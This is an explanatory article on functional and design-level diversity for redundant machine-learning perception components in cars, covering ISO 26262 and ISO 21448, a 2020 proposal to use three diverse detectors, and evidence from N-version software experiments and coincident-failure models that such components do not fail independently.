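# Functional diversity and N-version design in redundant machine-learning components for cars

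## Systematic failures and why identical copies do not prevent them

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use learned components, which are pieces of software trained on data to do tasks such as finding pedestrians in camera images or reading road signs. A car maker can install several side by side so that one corrects or compensates for another. Engineers call this redundancy and have long used it to guard against parts breaking. It helps with learned components only if they do not fail together.

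Suppose a car detects pedestrians with a neural network that receives a camera image and returns a box around each person in it. A man crouches at the kerb to tie his shoe, and the network returns no box. As a safeguard, the car runs a second copy of the network on a second processor, but this copy receives the same image and also returns no box. Neither processor has a defect. The copies make the same mistake because they have the same weights and perform the same arithmetic on the same pixels.

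The crouching man is a made-up example, but detectors do miss people more often in some postures than in others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities and compared miss-rates (the share of people a detector fails to find) between postures. They found that the detectors were biased against people with parallel legs, with straight elbows or seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of the car typically is. Miss-rates also rose when joints were hidden, especially those of the lower body. Even the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed about 8% of the pedestrians at a middling confidence threshold. These postures are common, so the result does not show how often detectors miss people in rare ones. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), which describes a collection of images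 for detecting people in orchards, includes poses closer to the crouching man's. It puts people who are falling or lying down in a separate group because such poses are less common and the person may be unable to move away.

### Random, systematic, or merely insufficient

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or disturbance. Engineers cannot predict when one will occur, but they can estimate how often such failures happen. Identical copies protect well against them. If a stray particle flips a bit in the first processor's memory and corrupts the detector there, the second copy almost certainly still works.

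A systematic failure comes from specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, which describes such errors as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar removes that cause. If a programmer swaps the red and blue values in the code that prepares images for the detector, every car with that code has the fault, and so does every spare copy of the code inside each car.

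A functional insufficiency is a limit of a component's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) gives a missed pedestrian and a wrongly predicted cyclist as examples. The case of the crouching man is another. Perhaps nobody made an identifiable mistake, and the training data held too few people in that position.

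The last two categories overlap for learned components, which can confuse readers who move between standards. The missed detection is a functional insufficiency because the network was never good enough at detecting crouching people. It is also systematic in the broad sense, because it stems from training and recurs whenever the network receives the same image. This recurrence matters most for redundancy, since a second network with the same weights has the same limitation.

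Functional insufficiencies are also more common than system faults, at least in one dataset. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended and a human took over) that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. They found that insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The figure is rough because companies described the causes in differing detail and often ambiguously. A disengagement on a test drive is also much less serious than a crash. Still, the data suggest that a backup that protects only against broken parts leaves most of the problem unsolved.

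ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the malfunction is systematic or a random hardware failure. It gives safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, and the level determines which safety measures the developer must apply. Under ASIL decomposition, a developer splits one requirement across sufficiently independent elements and develops each to a lower level. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers risk from functional insufficiencies.

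The newest standard, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers all three sources of trouble in AI elements: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In practice developers still divide the work between standards. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) addresses only the functional insufficiencies of a stop-sign detector and leaves hardware failures and conventional systematic faults to ISO 26262. ISO marked the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024, and a second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation.

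### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

It may seem odd to speak of the chance that a detector fails if the same image always produces the same miss. Part of the confusion comes from training, which does involve chance, such as which examples the developers happened to collect. But once training stops and the weights no longer change, the network is a fixed function, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. For any given input, it is either always right or always wrong.

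What remains random is which inputs arrive. Pai defines the failure probability accordingly:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is therefore the total probability that the car meets an input on which the network fails.

If a detector misses every crouching pedestrian and no one else, its failure probability per pedestrian equals the share of pedestrians who are crouching. If that share is one in 10,000 on one route and one in 500 on another that passes a playground, the failure probability is twenty times as high on the second route, even though the detector's weights are the same. A failure probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the component, and a figure from one city may not hold in another.

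A car takes many images of the same person, and missing the person in one of them is seldom dangerous. Hawkins relies on this in the stop-sign example, where the detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Extra frames are a kind of redundancy over time, but they have the same weakness as identical copies. While the person stays crouched, each frame looks much like the last, so thirty misses in a row are far more likely than they would be if the frames were independent trials.

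Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argued that for ordinary software the word "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not the sequence of failures a user sees. That sequence is uncertain because nobody knows exactly which inputs will come or which untried inputs would fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the same two reasons for language models. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, adds that engineers often struggle to reproduce even design-caused failures, because these can depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

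Not everyone accepts this. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further, saying that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems behind them. "Infeasible" seems too strong in principle, because the randomness lies in the environment and not in the code, though very small probabilities are certainly hard to estimate. The complaint about usefulness is fair, because an engineer cannot tell from a figure of one in 10,000 that the component fails on crouching people.

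### Common causes and the product rule

Redundancy means having more than one component or path for the same purpose. Diversity means making those components or paths different from one another, for example by using different sensors or algorithms. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the usual reason for adding diversity to redundancy, which is to make common-cause failures less likely, where two or more components fail from one shared cause.

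The attraction of redundancy comes from a piece of arithmetic. Let A be the event that one component fails and B the event that the other does. If the failures are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B)

If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Adding a third such detector would reduce the figure to one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that under this assumption of independence, one could build an arbitrarily reliable system from unreliable parts.

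Without the assumption, the rule reads

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

where the last term is the chance that the other component fails on an occasion when the first has failed. For two copies of one network that receive the same image, this chance is 1. Both miss one pedestrian in 1,000, exactly as a single detector would, and the second copy has bought nothing against this type of failure. Real pairs of different components fall somewhere between. If B fails on a tenth of the occasions when A fails, the pair misses one pedestrian in 10,000. That is ten times better than one detector and a hundred times worse than the product rule promises, so a safety case that simply multiplied the two miss-rates would be badly wrong even though the redundancy was worth having.

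It is not safe to assume that hardware failures are independent either. Littlewood and Strigini say this assumption is sometimes reasonable for physical components working in parallel, but often is not, because the components share an environment. For example, two processors in one hot enclosure can overheat together. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumption unwarranted for separately developed software.

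Identical copies also weaken fault detection, because many redundant systems compare two outputs and treat a difference as a sign of trouble. In a lockstep arrangement, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs cycle by cycle. ISO uses this arrangement to illustrate common mode failure. The comparison misses a fault only if both processors fail in exactly the same way, which random damage rarely causes. Two copies of a network, however, have the same blind spots, so when one misses an obstacle, the other does too. Both then report an empty road, and the comparison detects no fault.

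On its first flight, in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software to supply its guidance and attitude information. One was active and the other stood by to take over. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996), both failed simultaneously less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The inquiry board traced the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software, so a standby unit with the same software gave no protection. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's safety glossary, states more generally that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures because both elements have the same faulty behaviour.

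Components can also fail together without a common cause. One detector might miss the crouching man because its training data lacked such postures, while a quite different one misses him because a parked car hides his legs. This is a coincident failure, which means that two or more versions (components built to do the same task) fail on the same input or in the same situation, whatever the cause. Coincident failures can still occur after an engineer has removed every shared part and line of code, because some situations are hard for almost any detector.

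### Two ways to make components different

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) distinguishes two forms of diversity for learned components. With functional-level diversity, redundant components take different kinds of input or perform different functions towards the same safety requirement. With design-level diversity, or N-version design, they do the same task but differ in model, training data and development team.

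| Arrangement | What differs | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | The physical hardware | Model, training data, task, input and every learned blind spot |
| Functional-level diversity | The kind of input or the function | The safety requirement and the road situation |
| Design-level diversity | The model, the training data and the team | The task, its specification and often the sensor |

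A vehicle can combine design-level and functional diversity. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe a modified golf cart that recognises obstacles and measures their distance. For recognition, they suggest design-level diversity, with two different implementations of a neural network. For distance, the cart has functional diversity because it carries both a stereo camera and a LIDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser light.

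With functional diversity, a laser pulse reflects off the crouching man whether or not any network has learned his outline, although the reflection alone may not reveal that he is a person. With N-version design, two separately trained recognition networks might disagree about him, which would at least warn the car. But if both networks use images from the same camera, mud on the lens can hide him from both.

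## The 2020 proposal to use three differently built components

Morikawa and Matsubara distinguished the two forms of diversity while working on a practical problem. Developers were putting learned components into safety-critical functions but had almost no way to justify this under the functional safety standards. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO derived ISO 26262, does not recommend AI for correcting faults. Morikawa and Matsubara also read such standards as disallowing any design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. A learned component always has such a probability, because its outputs can be wrong even when its developers have followed a sound process.

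Morikawa and Matsubara assume that the developers have analysed the hazards and given the component a safety requirement. They propose five ways to meet it. The developers can add a separate monitor, install redundant components (the option that includes diversity), assess the development process, measure the rate of dangerous failures, or rely on a record of use in service.

### What the design requires

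Developers replace one learned component with three or more. These must differ in design and run on sufficiently independent elements, which might mean separate processors with separate power supplies. Morikawa and Matsubara accept either functional diversity or N-version design. A car could carry one detector each for camera, radar and LIDAR data, or three camera networks built by different teams and trained on different data.

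Each component also needs its own safety mechanisms. When these detect a fault, the component must go to a safe state and stop its output so that it does not disturb the others. Morikawa and Matsubara do not describe a voter, the logic that turns several outputs into one, so their design does not specify what the car should do when two components report a clear road and the third reports a pedestrian.

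Requiring each component to detect its own failures is more demanding than it seems. Hardware faults are often obvious, for example when a processor stops responding. But a network that misses a crouching man returns the same result as it would for an empty pavement. Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, points out that neural network classifiers produce a best-effort answer and that most have no default "don't know" output. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also warns against trusting these outputs blindly and calls for purpose-built monitors.

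A component could treat low confidence as a warning sign, but networks can also make errors with high confidence. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes early tests of a self-driving golf cart. Matsubara contributed to the project, as did Morikawa's company, Witz. The testers stood a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart, and in many cases the network identified the panel as a bed. It often detected a car as well, but with lower confidence. The input was unusual because the picture had a lot of blank white space around it. Still, a self-check based only on the top confidence score would have accepted the bed label.

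The self-checks therefore probably help little when a component misses a pedestrian. Nearly all the protection has to come from another component detecting that person.

### The argument from safe faults

Morikawa and Matsubara justify the number three by borrowing a rule about hardware. ISO 26262 calls a fault safe if it does not significantly raise the chance of violating a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement such as "the car must not leave its lane unintentionally". Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

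1. ISO 26262 lets engineers count a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as a safe fault, which needs no safety measures.
2. Engineers can treat a wrong output from a learned component like a component fault.
3. Functional-level or design-level diversity makes the components' wrong outputs independent.
4. Engineers can therefore count three simultaneous wrong outputs as a safe fault.

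Morikawa and Matsubara believe it is possible to apply the rule if the components work independently and the probability of failing the safety requirement does not rise much.

### Why three hardware faults count as safe

Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) report in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* that ISO 26262 treats failures involving more than two faults as safe "unless the safety concept requires the contrary". They relied on this rule when they checked the logic that switches a BMW automated driving system to its backup. Their checks therefore covered only 48 single failures and 2,256 ordered pairs. The pairs alone took seven days of computing, and there would have been 103,776 ordered triples.

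Considering no more than two failures at once is reasonable because hardware parts seldom fail. Engineers measure their failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Suppose three parts each fail at 100 FIT and nobody notices or repairs a failure during the car's life. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) gives 9,500 hours as a typical useful life. Over that time, each part has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three parts fail is about one in a billion, so an engineer loses very little by ignoring that combination.

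Morikawa and Matsubara observe that the safe-fault classification mentions no failure rate. In principle this helps their proposal, because the classification does not exclude components with high failure rates. But the rule is harmless only when failure rates are low, as they acknowledge later in the paper. They say the idea is acceptable for hardware because engineers assume its failure rates are quite low, and that getting learned components near such rates remains a technical problem.

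The exception that Schmid and colleagues quote also matters when a car relies on three detectors to meet one safety requirement. The simultaneous failure of all three would defeat the car's safety concept, so it would be odd to leave it out of the analysis on the grounds that triple failures are usually irrelevant.

The rule also has a limited scope. In its guidelines on the standard, ISO lists "safe fault" under the classification of random hardware faults. According to ISO's summary, the hardware part of the standard, which Morikawa and Matsubara cite for the rule, does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. In the earlier edition, ISO (2011) marked the annex on classifying hardware failure modes as informative, meaning it gives guidance rather than requirements. These limits do not rule out the analogy with learned components, but the analogy does not come from the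 standard.

### Treating a missed pedestrian as a component fault

Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge that their concept treats unintended outputs like component failures, whereas ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, attributes them to performance limits.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives this some support. It argues that most software failures take the form of an incorrect output for a given input, so engineers can analyse a learned component's failures like those of any other software. That seems right, but it only shows that a missed pedestrian resembles a software failure. Software failures are systematic, while the safe-fault rule concerns random hardware faults.

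Pai comes closer to supporting the argument, using an aircraft system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi. The system takes twelve images of a sign and must detect it in at least six. Pai models each image as an independent trial with a fixed chance of a miss, like a random hardware failure. If that chance is at most 0.1, the system misses the sign less often than the target of two in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai then enters the result in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how failures combine to cause an accident. Engineers normally use fault trees only for hardware failures, and Pai calls this step a departure from convention.

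Pai also accepts that successive images are too alike to be independent trials, so Pai uses the calculation only to set requirements and says that developers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images. Morikawa and Matsubara's argument relies more heavily on the assumption of independence, because it would use that assumption to show that the finished design is safe.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide problems by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this division to faults in a car's outward-facing sensors. A light detector that loses sensitivity has a random hardware failure under ISO 26262, whereas light scattering from airborne droplets exposes a performance limit under ISO 21448. Some cases span both categories, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural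 Network Limitations*, Pavlitska (2026) compares standards by which neural network weaknesses they cover, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. In that comparison, ISO 26262 covers none of the weaknesses and ISO 21448 covers several.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to pursue the idea. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety requirements. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* offers software that runs AI models redundantly and with diversity, so that a single fault, whether a random hardware fault or a model's misprediction, is less likely to cause a failure. This use of the analogy is more modest, because making a failure less likely does not require anyone to declare the remaining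 failures safe.

### Whether different designs fail independently

ISO 26262 classes failures that do not follow the product rule as dependent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms.

Several requirements in Morikawa and Matsubara's design guard against some kinds of dependence. Using separate elements protects against one broken part disabling every component, and stopping a faulty component's output keeps its failure from spreading to the rest. Neither helps when a parked van hides most of a child from every sensor on the car. Only diversity could help in that case, and it may not be enough if the child is almost entirely hidden.

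In the golf cart tests, a safety monitor was supposed to use LIDAR to find objects in the camera's blind spot. Bloomfield and colleagues found a case in which the LIDAR failed to detect an obstacle there, or measured its distance poorly. The testers moved the obstacle so that the LIDAR could detect it. One case in a cramped laboratory is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that gaps in the coverage of two different kinds of sensor can coincide.

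Morikawa and Matsubara write that either form of diversity "obviously" decreases systematic failures, but they neither report nor cite an experiment that shows this. Some decrease is plausible, since two different networks will usually disagree on at least some inputs. The claim that they fail independently is much stronger, and experiments with conventional software have found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

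### Three detectors that each miss one object in a hundred

Suppose that the three components are object detectors, that each misses 1% of relevant objects and that their misses are independent. Suppose also that the car responds if even one detector reports the object, so that it fails only when all three miss. The chance of that is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the car meets 1,000 relevant objects an hour, the expected rate of triple misses is

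1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 per hour

or one every 1,000 hours of driving. For comparison, Saxena (2021), in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a set of slides from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the ASIL D target for random hardware failures as 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The triple misses are 100,000 times as frequent.

The 1% and the 1,000 objects are illustrative figures, and ISO wrote the target for hardware. No rule requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ missed objects per hour. Many misses would also do no harm, because the object is far from the car's path or a detector finds it a moment later. Saxena similarly puts the necessary accuracy at 100% for objects in and around the planned path and at 0% for distant objects outside it. Saxena's slides treat detection accuracy as separate from the hardware target. They class it under systematic faults, for which they recommend rigorous testing and diverse redundancy.

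Crash statistics provide a benchmark that does not depend on hardware. Saxena converts the rate of non-fatal crashes in the United States in 2015 to between 51,000 and 102,000 FIT. One triple miss per 1,000 hours is a million FIT. At that rate, the car would do no worse than those drivers only if at most one in roughly ten to twenty triple misses ended in a crash, even if it never crashed for any other reason.

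The gap in failure rates between one detector and one piece of hardware is even wider. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses 3 FIT, or three failures in a billion hours, as an example figure for an electronic control unit. A single detector with a 1% miss rate would miss ten of the 1,000 objects every hour. A rule that works well for three control units therefore gives little assurance about three detectors.

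Morikawa and Matsubara's own proposal for measuring failure rates leads to the same difficulty. It comes from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors, and requires that

P > 1 − L/D

where P is the probability that an output falls within the safe range, L is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the system relies on the output. If L is 10⁻⁸ and D is 1,000, the chance of a wrong output must stay below 10⁻¹¹ per object. Three independent detectors would meet that only if each missed no more than about one object in 4,600. At a 1% miss-rate, the car would need six independent detectors.

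The specification also sorts sensor systems into performance classes from A to F, with F the strictest. A one-in-a-million chance of a wrong output satisfies class C. Class E allows a chance of 2.5 in 100 million, and Morikawa and Matsubara match it to the third of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508.

All of these figures assume that the detectors' misses are independent. Suppose instead that one object in 1,000 is so hard to see that all three detectors miss it, while each detector still misses 1% of objects overall. The car would then have about one triple miss an hour instead of one every 1,000 hours. Almost all of the triple misses would come from these hard objects, which account for only a tenth of each detector's errors.

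### The cost of redundancy

Morikawa and Matsubara compared their five concepts by giving each a rough score from 0 to 3 on four counts, where lower is better.

| Concept | Initial work | Extra hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Redundant learned components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
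| Quantitative evaluation of dangerous failures | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Redundancy has the worst score, one point below the maximum. The scores reflect the authors' judgement of cost and difficulty but don't estimate how much risk each concept removes, so an expensive concept could still be the safest.

Part of the expense comes from the integrity levels. Apart from ASIL decomposition, Morikawa and Matsubara know of no method for lowering the level of a learned component after the hazard analysis. They concede that each of the three components may therefore need protection against systematic failures at the original ASIL, and they also suggest assessing the development process. Developers could have to build three components and do the full safety work on each. If they use a separate monitor instead, the learned component needs only ordinary quality management,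 because the monitor takes over its integrity level.

Morikawa and Matsubara call the monitor the most applicable concept in practice, despite the extra hardware. They find process assessment and quantitative evaluation the most attractive for reducing development costs, and neither needs extra hardware. Process assessment would combine a documented training process with techniques for explaining a model's outputs, though they admit that no existing technique covers everything the standards require. Proven in use ties for the lowest score, but it requires the software and the chip to stay exactly the same for a long period, which is a year or more under IEC 61508. A developer who retrained the detector, for example after it missed a crouching man, would have to start the record again.

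## What conventional N-version software showed about shared failures

Morikawa and Matsubara's safe-fault argument works only if differently built components fail independently. Many engineers once assumed the same about conventional software, where N-version design originated, and researchers have been testing that assumption since the 1980s.

### One specification and several teams

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without contact with one another. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter compares their results at agreed points and normally passes on the majority's answer. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that writing the programs separately would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions.

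The conjecture could not be tested as it stood because "greatly reduce" is not a number. Some engineers made the stronger, more precise assumption that the versions' failures were statistically independent. They could then multiply the failure rates, and the results were so low that they seemed to justify savings elsewhere. Advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. They also argued that testers could run huge numbers of cases without working out the right answers, because two programs would rarely agree on a wrong one. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that developers could even buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

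By then the method was already in use. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when the results disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Earlier experiments had revealed common faults, but none could support a statistical conclusion about independence. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test independence statistically and published it in 1986. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students wrote in Pascal, could choose their own algorithms and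 were told not to discuss the work with one another.

Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for each program, because using the same set might have led programmers to remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results, and any difference from a well-tested reference program counted as a failure.

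The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To see what independence would predict, let P₀ be the chance that no version fails on an input and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the individual failure rates, and

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the versions failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, an excess of about 100 standard deviations, so they rejected independence. Under independence, three or more versions would fail together less than once in the million inputs, but this happened on 704 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

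Contact between the students doesn't seem to explain the shared failures, because programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to share about 0.3 failures.

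The faults behind these numbers were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the four failed on the same input only eight times. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. As a result, one of these programs failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

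A shared fault can therefore produce few shared failures or many. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, also caused many coincident failures. So an engineer who inspects two versions and finds no common mistake cannot conclude that they will fail separately.

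Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.07% of inputs for single versions to 0.004% for groups of three. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the voted groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, they mainly objected that the students had used a "casual programming process" and so had not practised N-version programming at all. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

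Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published method. Their programs also failed less often than those in the experiments with reported failure rates at UCLA, Avizienis's own university. Knight and Leveson conceded, however, that one of those experiments may have used deliberately hard inputs. The UCLA experiments also used students. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program had failures that coincided with those in the program of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

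The critics also thought the task too small to allow much diversity, because its specification ran to six pages, against 64 in a later UCLA study of flight control software. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves teams less room to differ. They seem to be right on this point, since the UCLA researchers conceded that they had overspecified part of the design.

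The UCLA researchers had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. This is not the contrary result they presented it as, because they counted faults and never tested whether failures coincided.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson counted a voted system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that such a system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Whether producing no answer counts as a failure depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red when the programs disagree, but an aircraft about to land may need an answer.

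The best evidence on the dispute comes from a NASA-led study in which four universities produced 20 programs for an aircraft's inertial measurement unit. The teams used a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly took part. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Estimates of how much voting reduces failures differ widely. Knight and Leveson's table implies a thirtyfold reduction for the average set of three versions, whereas Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives an unbiased estimate of only fourfold.

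Bishop's review also partly supports the critics. In a later flight control experiment with a stricter process and much heavier testing, no fault appeared in more than two of the twelve versions. The average set of three versions was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, even before the final round of acceptance tests. Better development seems to reduce shared faults, but that experiment did not establish that the versions failed independently either.

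### Where the shared failures come from

Many experiments suggest that the specification is a source of shared failures. Bishop describes a German project on reactor shutdown software in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, and 10 of them were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but few of the specification faults, which separate teams are most likely to share. In another reactor project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland made no design errors that testing could find. All seven faults they left came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and two of the seven appeared in two versions.

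Programs can also fail together when their faults are unrelated. Suppose two versions of a program each check several conditions and report "true" if any of them holds. An error that wrongly makes one condition false affects the output only when all the others are false too. Because both versions receive the same input, this happens in both at the same time, which exposes their unrelated errors together. Bishop calls this error masking and calculates that in a task like the missile program, which combines many conditions in this way, it could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts.

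Knight and Leveson's task may therefore have been close to a worst case. But masking probably doesn't fully explain the shared failures. The pair with 323 shared failures failed together a thousand times as often as independence would predict, and the NASA programs still failed together despite having little scope for masking.

### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that we should expect coincident failures even if no team influences another. They imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write to a specification, and treat each development project as a random draw from it. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. The argument doesn't depend on a person having written the program, so it applies to learned versions as well.

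A single version fails on a random input with probability E[θ], which is the average difficulty, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. Now draw two versions independently. For one particular input x, knowing that the first version fails reveals nothing about the second, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the value given by the product rule. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and cannot be negative. It is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult, which is hard to imagine for any real task. Keeping teams separate, however strictly, therefore cannot guarantee independent failures.

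Two versions can fail independently on each input but not overall, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.3. A single version then fails with probability

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0040

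Two versions fail together with probability

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.00090

If the two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.000016. They fail together about 57 times as often as that, and three quarters of a version's failures occur on hard inputs. Once one version has failed, the probability that the other also fails rises from 0.4% to 23%.

Eckhardt and Lee also derive the failure probability of a majority vote. At least two of three versions fail on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.216 for a hard input and about 0.000003 for an easy one, which gives an overall rate of 0.0022.

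| | One version fails | Two versions fail together | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.0040 | 0.000016 | 0.000048 |
| With 1% hard inputs | 0.0040 | 0.00090 | 0.0022 |

Voting removes nearly all the failures on easy inputs but only slightly more than a quarter of those on hard ones, so the total falls by barely half. If the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.6, most of the versions would usually be wrong on them, and voting would fail on 65% of those inputs, compared with 60% for a single version.

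The model explains why failures coincide but cannot predict how often they will in a new project. Estimating θ(x) would require many independently written versions of the same program, but a real project has two or three. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that someone has to measure how the finished versions fail together.

### Forcing the teams to work differently

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller asked what happens when a manager makes them differ, for example by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Each way of working, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and the probability that one version of each kind fails on the same input becomes

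P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than the product rule predicts.

In the same example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for A and a different 1% are hard for B. The two versions then fail together with probability 0.000007, less than half the rate expected if they failed independently. But if even a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the joint failure rate rises to 0.000096, about six times the independent rate. That is still roughly a ninth of the rate for two versions built in the same way.

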